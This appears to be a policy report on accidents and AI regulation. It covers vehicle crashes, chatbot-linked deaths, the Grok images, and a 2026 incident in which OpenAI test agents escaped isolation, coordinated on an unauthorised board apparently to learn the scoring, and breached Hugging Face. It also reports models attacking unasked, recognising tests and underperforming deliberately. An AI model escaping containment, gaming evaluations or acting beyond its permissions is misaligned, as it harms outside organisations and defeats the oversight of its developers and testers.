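The NTSB named the operator's inattention as the probable cause, since she had been looking at her phone. It listed Uber's poor safety culture and Arizona's weak oversight among the contributing factors. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the operator pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The NTSB wanted the federal government to require every company to submit a safety assessment before testing on public roads. In June 2021, the government instead introduced a duty to report crashes after they happen.

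California reacted faster in the Cruise case because it could suspend the company's permits. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her, stopped, and then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. The state suspended Cruise's driverless permits 22 days later. It said the cars were unsafe and the company had misrepresented what happened, because staff had not told officials about the dragging. Cruise disputed this at first, but in 2024 it admitted filing a false report with the federal road safety regulator and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine. Its owner, General Motors, stopped funding the robotaxi business that December.

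Liability took much longer to determine in a Florida case about driver-assistance software, which steers and brakes but needs a driver to keep watching. In April 2019 a Tesla using the company's Autopilot software ran through a T-junction in Key Largo and hit a parked car while the driver was reaching for a dropped phone. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, aged 22, and severely injured her boyfriend. Tesla blamed the driver entirely, partly because his foot on the accelerator had overridden the car's cruise control. On 1 August 2025 a federal jury found Tesla one-third responsible and ordered it to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

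The Tesla verdict came more than six years after the crash. An expert working for the plaintiffs had to recover crash data that Tesla had said it couldn't find, so a family with less money or a less determined lawyer might have lost. The federal regulator was only slightly faster. It opened an investigation of Autopilot in 2021, and in December 2023 Tesla recalled about two million cars to add warnings for inattentive drivers.

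### Chatbots and fake intimate images

Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations with a character on Character.AI, which offers chatbots with invented personalities. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October under ordinary product liability and negligence law. No public body investigates such deaths as the NTSB investigates crashes, so most of what outsiders know comes from her complaint. The company agreed to settle in January 2026, before a jury heard the evidence.

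A California state senator introduced a bill on companion chatbots in January 2025, and the governor signed it in October. The law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026, 22 months after Setzer's death. Operators must have a procedure for responding to users who express suicidal thoughts, including referral to a crisis service. If they know a user is a minor, they must also, at least every three hours, remind the user to take a break and repeat that the chatbot is not human. People harmed by a violation can sue.

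A second death suggests that referrals alone are not enough. Adam Raine, aged 16, died in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI. The company replied in court that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. It had also acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. California's later law limiting how long children can use a companion chatbot addresses that weakness more directly than SB 243. In Congress, Senators Curtis and Schiff have proposed a national framework, according to Curtis's office (*Curtis, Schiff Introduce Bipartisan Legislation to Protect Children from AI Chatbot Risks*).

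Fake intimate images led to a European ban, but the first scandal did not prompt it. In September 2023, more than 20 girls in the Spanish town of Almendralejo learned that boys had used an app to turn ordinary photographs of them into nudes. A juvenile court gave 15 schoolchildren a year's probation under existing criminal law. The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, required labels on deepfakes but did not ban tools that undress people.

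A much larger case followed at the end of 2025, when users of the social network X prompted its chatbot, Grok, to undress women and children in photographs. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days. The European Commission opened an investigation within weeks under the EU's law on online platforms. The EU was already amending the AI Act, and legislators added the ban on AI systems that make such images, as well as a ban on systems that make child sexual abuse material. The ban on sexualised images has applied since 2 December 2026, about 11 months after the Grok scandal and more than three years after Almendralejo.

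### The breach of Hugging Face

Hugging Face hosts AI models and data for other developers. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well its agents could attack computer systems when some of them got out of the supposedly isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), the attack lasted from 11 to 13 July, and OpenAI found only on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. Hugging Face had announced the breach on 16 July.

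METR, one of the two outside organisations that OpenAI allowed to investigate, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* on 26 August 2026. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring worked.

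It is unclear which law the breach broke. American computer-crime law generally requires intent, and nobody appears to have intended the breach. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. The state's attorney general is nevertheless suing OpenAI over the breach, according to Wiblin's *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*.

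Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) describes incidents similar to this breach. They began in April, and Anthropic disclosed them on 30 July. In September the Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents had probed American government websites during the summer.

No federal agency has a standing duty to investigate such accidents. Lau and colleagues report that more than two dozen members of the House of Representatives have joined a new AI safety caucus, which intends to examine the causes of system malfunctions. The caucus will depend on members' contacts in industry and government, whereas the National Transportation Safety Board can demand records and testimony.

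### The kill switch bill

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. Two days later Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act in the House. *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from Lieu's office, presents the bill as a response to the breach. The bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, to report incidents and to preserve forensic records.

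Under the bill, the Department of Homeland Security could order a slowdown or a shutdown after consulting the Commerce Department and intelligence officials. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), the bill covers a system if the computing to train it would cost over $100 million and it earned its operator at least $500 million in the previous year. Defying an emergency order could cost $20 million a day.

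The bill might not have applied to the breach that prompted it. It covers systems offered to outside customers, and the breach involved a model that OpenAI had not released. It also covers only incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing", and the attack began inside a test. A court might decide that the test ended once the agents entered another company's computers, but the breach would still have involved an unreleased model.

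Even if the bill had applied, it might have changed little in July. It would give developers 15 days to report an incident, and OpenAI disclosed this one eight days after the attack ended. OpenAI also moved to contain the agents once it understood what they had done. But it took a week to find out, which was the more serious problem, and a kill switch doesn't help until someone knows to use it. Covering internal models and requiring developers to monitor their tests would address the breach better.

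### The broader bills

The FRONTIER Act, introduced on the same day, grew out of a 269-page draft that the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan had released on 4 June, five weeks before the attack. *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026) describes the draft. The act would require large developers to publish plans for managing severe risks, report safety incidents and undergo independent audits. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the auditors and have 180 days to write the main rules, according to *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from Trahan's office.

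The July version would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The bill's text, *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), also from Trahan's office, defines a catastrophic risk as one that could materially contribute, in a single incident, to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in damage.

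FRONTIER's reporting duty covers much smaller events. According to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, a developer would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, down from 15 days in the June draft, and three of the four kinds of incident need not involve any harm. One of the four is loss of control, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the July breach. In August, Suhas Subramanyam, another sponsor of the June draft, wanted to add rules on containing models during tests (Kelley, 2026, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*).

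Anthropic offered Congress a weaker bill. Under the draft, which leaked in October, developers would test their models, publish safety plans and submit to independent evaluators, whom they could pay. The government could stop a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of deaths or damage on the same scale as in FRONTIER, caused by a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's control. Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) points out that no incident disclosed so far had caused harm on that scale. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* explains that only the Commerce Department could suspend a model, and that it would first have to persuade a federal judge in Washington. The draft would also have overridden some state laws.

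Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make it legally harder to stop a dangerous model than it is today. Events in June support his point, because the Commerce Department used an export law to force Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks without having to prove an imminent catastrophe to a judge.

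One argument for Anthropic's caution is that a president who disliked a company could abuse a broad shutdown power. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI makes this point in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Bullock agrees that the draft is weaker than FRONTIER, but he prefers Anthropic's provisions on auditors' access to information. Mowshowitz thinks the company put its business interests first. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since gone further. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, he proposed on 30 November letting the government block unsafe models, and possibly making developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to build its successor.

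Two stronger bills had appeared by 4 December. Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced in the Senate on 3 December according to Targeted News Service, would create a licensing system requiring developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act comes from two House Democrats, Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from Jacobs's office, cites models that "break out of test environments" as a reason for the bill.

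Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) compare the three broad bills in *The strongest AI bills yet* and consider the SAFE AI Act the most demanding. Under the act, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before anyone used them, even internally. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models take against outsiders, which is what happened to Hugging Face. The government could limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of AI research. These powers would let it restrict recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do most of the work of building their successors.

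| Proposal | Main duties | Power to stop a model | Timing | Position on 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Keep a working means of shutdown; report incidents | Homeland Security can order a slowdown or shutdown | Rules due 90 days after enactment | In a House committee, with sponsors from both parties |
| Anthropic's draft | Testing, published plans, independent evaluation | Commerce can ask a judge to halt a model | Evaluators report an imminent risk within 72 hours | Circulated privately |
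| FRONTIER Act | Published plans, incident reports, independent audits | Commerce can act against an imminent catastrophic risk | Main rules due in 180 days under the July version | Trahan is revising it; Obernolte has not joined the new version |
| MONITOR Act | Licence for advanced models | Government can refuse approval | Approval comes before each release | Newly introduced in the Senate |
| SAFE AI Act | Government safety standards and embedded evaluators | Commerce can block a release or order an emergency halt | Emergency powers almost at once; most other duties after 18 months | Discussion draft, with sponsors from both parties |

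Hashim and his colleagues consider the 18-month wait the SAFE AI Act's biggest problem. If it became law in March 2027, most of its duties would begin in September 2028. Wiblin believes full recursive self-improvement could become possible as early as the summer of 2027, in which case the limits would arrive too late. But officials need time to write standards and hire evaluators, and the EU had to postpone its rules for high-risk AI when the standards were not ready. A shorter deadline might lead to another postponement, so officials would have to rely mostly on the emergency powers until the duties began.

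Other members of Congress have proposed narrower rules or gone much further. The Stop Rogue AI Act, which cites the Hugging Face breach, would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling agents. The American AI Security Act would give the National Security Agency 30 days, or 60 with an extension, to examine a powerful model before release. The developer could release the model if the government missed its deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*. Senator Bernie Sanders wants to ban superintelligence permanently and imprison executives who break the ban, and he plans to revive his bill in January (TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*).

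### Prospects

None of these proposals had become law by 4 December. Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets on 3 January must start again. Lieu wants a vote on his kill switch proposal before then. In January he joins the Democratic leadership in the House, which will make it easier for him to get a vote later.

The Democrats will hold at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Overriding a Trump veto would take about 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate, even if every Democrat supported the bill. Trump has called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". AP also reported in *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that there was no clear agreement on what a final bill should contain. The emergency powers and the reporting duties seem most likely to attract Republicans, since versions of both have already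 had Republican sponsors.

A new California law could come sooner. The governor has recommended emergency shutdown powers, continuous independent evaluation and limits on the computing power companies use for automated AI research. The legislature returns on 7 December, and the incoming governor supports the plan. Wiblin, who strongly favours it, expects court challenges.

### Why accidents lead to laws

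Accidents rarely give lawmakers new ideas, but they can strengthen the case for existing ones. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill requiring shutdown capabilities, but the governor vetoed it (Carnegie Endowment, *The State of State AI Law*, 2025). In 2025 two senators proposed compulsory government tests for dangers including loss of control (Biometric Update, *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*). The Hugging Face breach gave supporters of these ideas an example that voters could understand, and it made the status quo harder to defend. On 16 September, for instance, campaign groups cited the summer's incidents in a letter arguing that voluntary transparency must come with binding federal standards (ARI, 2026).

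The political scientist John Kingdon described such moments as policy windows, in which a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics briefly coincide. Thomas Birkland later found that disasters change the agenda most where an organised group is ready to use them. American seismologists and engineers used earthquakes to press for new laws, but for a long time no comparable group did so after hurricanes. The European ban on undressing tools fits this account, because a suitable bill was already moving through the legislature when the Grok scandal broke.

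Critics object that laws passed after accidents tend to fit the last accident. The objection partly applies to SB 243, since its referral duty would have added little in the Raine case. The kill switch bill's definitions may exclude even the last accident, and its sponsors introduced it five weeks before METR explained what the agents had done. By contrast, the NTSB spent 20 months on the Uber crash and looked beyond the distracted operator to the company's safety culture and the state's oversight. The SAFE AI Act, which took four months to prepare, also covers dangers beyond the breach that no accident has yet demonstrated. Holding an inquiry before legislating helps lawmakers avoid narrow rules, though public attention may fade while they wait for the findings.

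A near miss may also lead to nothing. The breach damaged one company but killed nobody, and many politicians did not treat it as urgent. In September the Speaker of the House said that AI legislation could not be rushed. Eleven AI bills had cleared a committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

Congress took about eight months to act after a poisonous medicine killed about 100 people, so five months is too short to conclude that it has ignored the warning. The debate has also shifted since July, when FRONTIER would have overridden state laws on transparency, audits and incident reporting. None of the three broad bills now overrides stronger state laws. The breach, the elections and the warnings from AI executives probably all contributed to this change.

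Agencies can respond to near misses more quickly if they already have the power to act. California suspended Cruise's permits although the pedestrian survived, and the Commerce Department stopped Anthropic's models in June without waiting for a disaster. Lawmakers therefore have a strong reason to create emergency powers early, even if they leave detailed standards until later. Agencies still depend on honest reports to use these powers, as Cruise's omission showed.

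These famous cases are not a fair sample of accidents. Journalists are more likely to report a death if a new technology caused it or a lawsuit followed, and companies may never disclose what happens in their own tests. An accident that preceded a law is also easier to remember than one that changed nothing. The American count of factory deaths helps correct for this, because Layne looked for every case and none led to a federal standard for robots.

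| Case | Rule that already applied | First official response | New binding rule on the harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory death in Alabama, June 2016 | Lockout rule of 1989 | Proposed fines after 6 months | None |
| Uber test car, March 2018 | Traffic and criminal law; no test permit | Suspension after 8 days | Federal crash reporting after 3 years 3 months |
| Tesla crash in Florida, April 2019 | Product liability | Federal investigation after 2 years 4 months; verdict after 6 years 3 months | None; Tesla recalled cars after 4 years 8 months |
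| Cruise robotaxi, October 2023 | State permits and federal crash reporting | Suspension after 22 days | None needed for the suspension |
| Sewell Setzer's death, February 2024 | Product liability and negligence | No public inquiry into the death | California's SB 243, in force after 22 months |
| Grok images, from December 2025 | Criminal law and EU platform law | EU investigation after about a month | EU ban, in force after about 11 months |
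| Hugging Face breach, July 2026 | Uncertain | Bill in Congress 10 days after the attack ended | No federal law by 4 December, nearly 5 months later |

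## Tests and forecasts: evidence of danger before harm

Most of the new rules in the case reports came after someone died or a company suffered a breach. Lawmakers could act before harm occurs if they trusted other evidence, such as a test showing that a model can break into a hospital's network.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is meant to help lawmakers with the "evidence dilemma", the risk of acting too early or too late. California's SB 53 also tries to ease this dilemma. AI's abilities change quickly, but researchers need time to learn how the changes affect society. The dilemma arises mainly because scientists cannot reliably predict how a model will behave and because developers know things about their models that outsiders do not. Better tests and more disclosure would help, but they would not make a company care about a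 known danger that falls mainly on strangers, which the report treats as a separate problem.

Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explained in October 2025, in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track*, why they had started to publish updates between editions of their annual report. According to the 2026 edition, which appeared in February and used evidence published before December, current systems could not yet cause a loss of control, meaning AI operating outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. OpenAI contained them, so the judgement may have been correct on that strict definition, but a lawmaker who found it reassuring in February would have had little warning of the break-in.

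### How forecasts have fared

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts and "superforecasters", people with excellent records in earlier prediction contests, about AI milestones. The experts gave an 8.6% chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the superforecasters gave 2.3%. AI systems reached it in July 2025. Across four questions, this one and others about tests of mathematics, general knowledge and reading, the experts had given the actual outcome an average probability of about 25%, and the superforecasters about 10%. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026) reports that the median expert still seems to be substantially underestimating progress.

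Predictions about practical use have often erred the other way, by expecting too much too soon. In 2016 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because software would outperform them within five years. In 2019 Elon Musk expected Tesla to have a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Musk was selling cars, so his forecast is weaker evidence than Hinton's of how well experts predict. Both mistakes fit what the *International AI Safety Report* calls the "evaluation gap", in which a system does well in tests and then disappoints in real work. Forecasting harm therefore requires predicting both a system's abilities and its practical use.

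The institute found no clear relationship between people's accuracy on the short-term questions and how likely they thought a catastrophe was, so lawmakers cannot settle the argument about that risk by listening to whoever has the best record, either.

Forecasts can be more useful when they are conditional. *Forecasting LLM-enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (2025) surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity on the yearly chance of a human-caused epidemic that killed more than 100,000 people. The median answer was 0.3%. It rose to 1.5% if a language model could match a team of top virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, and fell back to 0.4% if governments and developers also adopted certain safeguards. Most of the experts did not expect a model to match the virologists before 2030, but testers found that one already had.

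The experts were badly wrong about the date, but they had also estimated how much the ability would matter and said which safeguards would help. Their probabilities are opinions, and no one can check a risk of 1.5% a year against experience. Still, a government that had agreed in advance to require the safeguards once a model passed the test would not have needed to predict the date.

### How a conditional rule works

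A conditional rule imposes a duty only when a model shows a particular ability. Companies' safety frameworks contain many such rules, usually called "if-then commitments". A legislature could write its own, such as one that applies when a model shows it could let an unskilled criminal shut down a hospital.

The rule has to name that danger precisely. A phrase such as "serious cyber risk" invites a dispute like the one OpenAI had with a watchdog group over how to interpret a framework.

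Officials then need a test, perhaps one in which the model attacks a simulated hospital network with the tools a criminal could get. Testers should switch off the model's safeguards, since a criminal might find a way around them.

The capability threshold could be success in 5% of attempts. Detecting a success rate this low takes many attempts, because a model that succeeds 5% of the time has a 36% chance of failing 20 times in a row. With 60 attempts, the chance that it fails every time falls to about 5%.

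The threshold also needs a safety margin, because models improve between tests. If an ability doubles every four months and the company tests it every six, it can grow almost threefold from one test to the next. The threshold should therefore be about a third of the level that officials consider dangerous.

The rule then sets the developer's duties, which might be to restrict the model to customers it has vetted, protect the weights from theft and monitor use. The developer has to prepare these measures before the model reaches the threshold, or it will be unable to comply. Companies currently attach very different duties to similar risk labels. According to the *International AI Safety Report*, Meta's framework requires it to stop developing a model with "critical" risk, whereas Microsoft's requires further review and mitigation.

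Finally, someone has to decide whether the model has crossed the threshold and whether the safeguards are good enough. Under a voluntary framework, the developer usually decides, and the report found no established way for outsiders to validate a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. A law could have a government institute or a licensed auditor decide instead.

Conditional rules let people who disagree about the future agree on a policy. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to disable a hospital loses little by accepting such a rule, because it requires only testing until a test shows that a model can do so. However, these rules cover only dangers that someone has thought to name.

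### Computation or ability

Legislatures have mostly used the amount of computation in training, rather than measured ability, to decide which AI models to regulate. Under the EU AI Act, regulators presume that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. California, New York and Illinois set the threshold for a frontier model ten times higher, at 10²⁶. A model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations would therefore be subject to the EU's heavier duties but to none of the duties in the three state laws.

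| | Training computation | Measured ability |
|---|---|---|
| When the developer knows the result | Before training, from its plans | After testing a trained model |
| What an outsider needs to check it | Records of chips and running time | Access to the model without its safeguards |
| How it can catch a harmless model | The model is large but has no dangerous skill | The model passes a written test but gives little practical help |
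| How it can miss a dangerous model | The developer trained it efficiently, or it gains ability from extra computation during use | The test is too easy to fail, or the model performs below its ability |

A Chinese model shows how a computation threshold can miss. DeepSeek reported training its V3 model on 14.8 trillion tokens (fragments of text), with 37 billion of the model's parameters active for each token. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token, so

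6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

which is a third of the EU's threshold and a thirtieth of the American one. DeepSeek then built its R1 model on V3 with comparatively little further training, and reported results in mathematics and programming close to those of OpenAI's best released model at the time. R1 was not necessarily dangerous, but the calculation gives no sign of how capable it was.

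The problem has grown since legislators chose these thresholds. Developers increasingly improve results by letting a model use more computation while it answers, which thresholds based on training computation do not count. The EU can partly correct for this because the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk, and a developer whose model is above it may argue that the model poses no such risk.

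A computation threshold is still a reasonable trigger for light duties. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that if a law only requires developers to register large models, including a harmless one just creates some unnecessary paperwork. Banning a model's release would require much better evidence. Governments could therefore test models above the threshold and use the results to decide which to restrict. This would still miss efficient models below the threshold, unless officials could also order tests of individual models there.

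### When a threshold led to restrictions

OpenAI's framework rates a model "High" if it could amplify existing ways of causing severe harm and "Critical" if it could introduce unprecedented ones. OpenAI first treated a released model as High for cyberattacks in February 2026, as a precaution. In August it said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and it paused internal work on the model that did not meet stricter controls. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September, according to its *Path to Astra*, and began releasing it two days later. Only a small group of testers would get Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and the public version refuses advanced cyber requests.

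This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does with a valuable product. It is a weaker example of a warning before harm, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face seven weeks earlier. Pressure after the breach may have made the company more cautious than the framework alone would have. OpenAI also chose the threshold, ran the process and decided that its safeguards were adequate. The 2025 version of the framework called for halting further development of a Critical model until the safeguards met a matching standard, but no outside body had to agree that they had.

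Astra also shows why tests should measure what a model does unasked as well as what it can do, since limiting which customers can request an attack does not prevent attacks that nobody requested. The British government's AI Security Institute ran a pre-release version in a simulation with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2% of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, which tampers with software that other people install, although nobody had asked for one and the targets were out of bounds. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so in 6.3% of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026).

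### The biology trial

The most careful test of whether AI helps beginners with dangerous laboratory work is a randomised trial reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). In the trial, 153 novices used either language models and the internet or the internet alone to attempt laboratory tasks that together resembled producing a virus from genetic material. Of those with AI, 5.2% completed the core tasks, compared with 6.6% of those without it, a difference that chance could easily explain.

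The trial had a real laboratory and a comparison group, so it measured help that people could use. Its result suggests that the troubleshooting test in the forecasting study may be a poor trigger, since a model can answer a virologist's questions without making a beginner competent in the laboratory.

The result does not establish that the models were harmless, because so few people finished that the trial could have missed a sizeable effect. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. In cell culture, 69% of them succeeded, compared with 55% of the group without AI. Combining the results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

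The larger problem was timing. Participants worked in the laboratory from June to August 2025, but the results did not appear until February 2026, after developers had replaced the models. By October 2026, no comparable laboratory result had appeared for that year's models. Anthropic wrote in its *System Card: Claude Fable 5 & Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers, but judged that it had not crossed the company's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons. Outsiders cannot easily check that judgement, and it neither confirms nor contradicts the trial because it concerns skilled attackers.

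Researchers can still use a slow trial to find out which quick tests predict practical help. They could also keep the laboratory open and add each new model as another group, which would save the months of preparation but not the weeks the biology takes.

### What other tests miss

Many tests consist of short tasks. METR measures a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. By May 2026 the best measured model had reached at least 16 hours, and METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks could not give reliable figures above that. Someone planning an attack over several months needs abilities that such a test does not cover. As scores approach the top of the scale, the test also stops distinguishing a slightly better model from a much better one.

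Models can also score well on tests despite having faults. The *International AI Safety Report* describes an experiment in which researchers trained language models to sound warm. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet scored about as well as before on standard tests.

Models have changed their behaviour when they recognised a test, and in experiments they have deliberately underperformed. In August 2026 the nonprofit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who appeared to be asking. Krywko reports in *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?* that the average effects were small, but the models gave more cautious answers to people who seemed to work at AI companies. Older models sometimes mentioned in their written reasoning that they had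 recognised the person. Testers have lost this useful clue because newer models no longer mention it.

Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, wants auditors to sample a model's behavior when it has no indication that it is being watched. Jacob Steinhardt, who heads Transluce, objects that random samples do not reveal new problems before they happen. Samples of ordinary use include few attempts at a catastrophic attack, but a model may be able to detect that a staged attack is a test.

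Auditors depend on companies for most of this work. Chiodo argues that a million documents are useless without access to the staff who understand them. Evaluators embedded in a company would have that access, but Chiodo and the law professor Lilian Edwards fear that these evaluators would come to think like its employees. Without a common standard for audits, a favourable report may also reflect the questions auditors chose more than the model itself.

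These weaknesses limit how far a government can rely on monitoring. In the earlier example with a loss of 1,000, monitoring was the best choice only if warnings arrived in time in more than 96% of dangerous cases. Nobody has shown that tests of frontier models give timely warnings nearly that often. When a safeguard fails a test, that is strong evidence that it is inadequate, but a clean result is much weaker evidence that a model is safe.

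### How much proof to demand

If tests are this imperfect, lawmakers must decide how much evidence is enough. In 2024 the Stanford researcher Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued that governments should have strong evidence of the risks before adopting "highly committal" policies. They also wanted research on marginal risk, the danger that AI adds to what people can already do with existing tools. The biology trial measured this by giving both groups internet access.

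Casper and his co-authors reply that the available evidence is biased towards delay. Companies publish what suits them. Microsoft, for example, never released a full account of why its Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023. Harms that are easy to measure get more attention than subtle ones, and an unprecedented disaster produces no data until it happens. The space shuttle *Challenger* had flown nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Tobacco and fossil fuel companies also spent decades calling for more research to delay regulation.

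Casper and colleagues therefore separate substantive rules, which limit what a developer may do, from process rules, which govern how the developer works and what it records. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule and a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Process rules produce missing information, so ignorance is a reason to adopt them, even though it can be a reason to postpone substantive rules. Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registration of models, outside risk assessments and incident reports. As of February 2025, the EU had fully adopted nine of them and the United States one, though the state laws have since added more.

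Casper and his co-authors argue that the threat of a lawsuit can discourage a developer from creating the evidence that a court or legislature would need. Lawyers often advise companies not to write down dangers, because a victim's lawyer could use the document in court. A regulatory duty to document risks removes that option. They would also let courts compare a developer's records with those of its competitors, which no country they examined allowed.

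Bommasani's group has a good answer to the charge of delay. It applies the high standard of evidence to highly committal policies, and has since proposed much of what its critics want: testing before release, more public disclosure, monitoring for harm afterwards and legal protection for independent researchers. It also acknowledges that industries have misused calls for evidence. With weak evidence, a government may act on an exaggerated fear and entrench a rule against the wrong danger. Casper and his co-authors criticised the 2024 essay before the group published these proposals. They also complained that five of its authors had undisclosed ties to companies, which is a reason to read the essay carefully but does not refute it.

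Much of the remaining disagreement concerns substantive rules. Casper and his co-authors say little about when there is enough evidence to justify one, and they may be too confident that process rules impose little burden and produce useful information. New York City's audit requirement for hiring software, a process rule, had produced only a couple of dozen public audits after a year. Bommasani's group has no agreed method for deciding whether evidence of an unprecedented harm is good enough. A conditional rule could help both sides, because they would have to settle the standard of evidence before they knew what the evidence would show.

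### Restriction or resilience

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor doubt that restricting models is the right aim. They have argued that estimates of the probability of catastrophe from highly advanced AI are not meaningful, because there are no past cases to calibrate them against. In *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they recommend reducing uncertainty and building resilience, which is society's ability to withstand attacks and accidents. They think drastic measures based on fear of uncontrollable superintelligence would make things worse.

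A resilient hospital would repair its software quickly, keep offline backups and practise working without its computers. These measures also help against human hackers, so the money is not wasted if the feared model never appears. Narayanan and Kapoor argue in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* that a rule aimed at a few developers has a single point of failure. Once a thief or a less careful developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model, restrictions on the original no longer protect anyone, but the hospital's backups still work.

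The best reply is that resilience takes time to build. A country has thousands of hospitals, many with old equipment and little money, while a model can go from High to Critical in seven months. Some harms also can't be reversed, such as deaths in the first weeks of a pandemic, even if better vaccines may shorten it. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that governments have been reluctant to invest in resilience, and warn that those that neglect it may be forced into harsher and less effective restrictions later.

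Limiting access to a dangerous ability can allow time for these defences. If trusted defenders can use a model to find and repair flaws before the public gets it, the restriction needs to last only until they finish the repairs. A conditional rule could set that limit in advance by allowing wider access once there is evidence that hospitals and other likely targets have fixed the flaws the model found.
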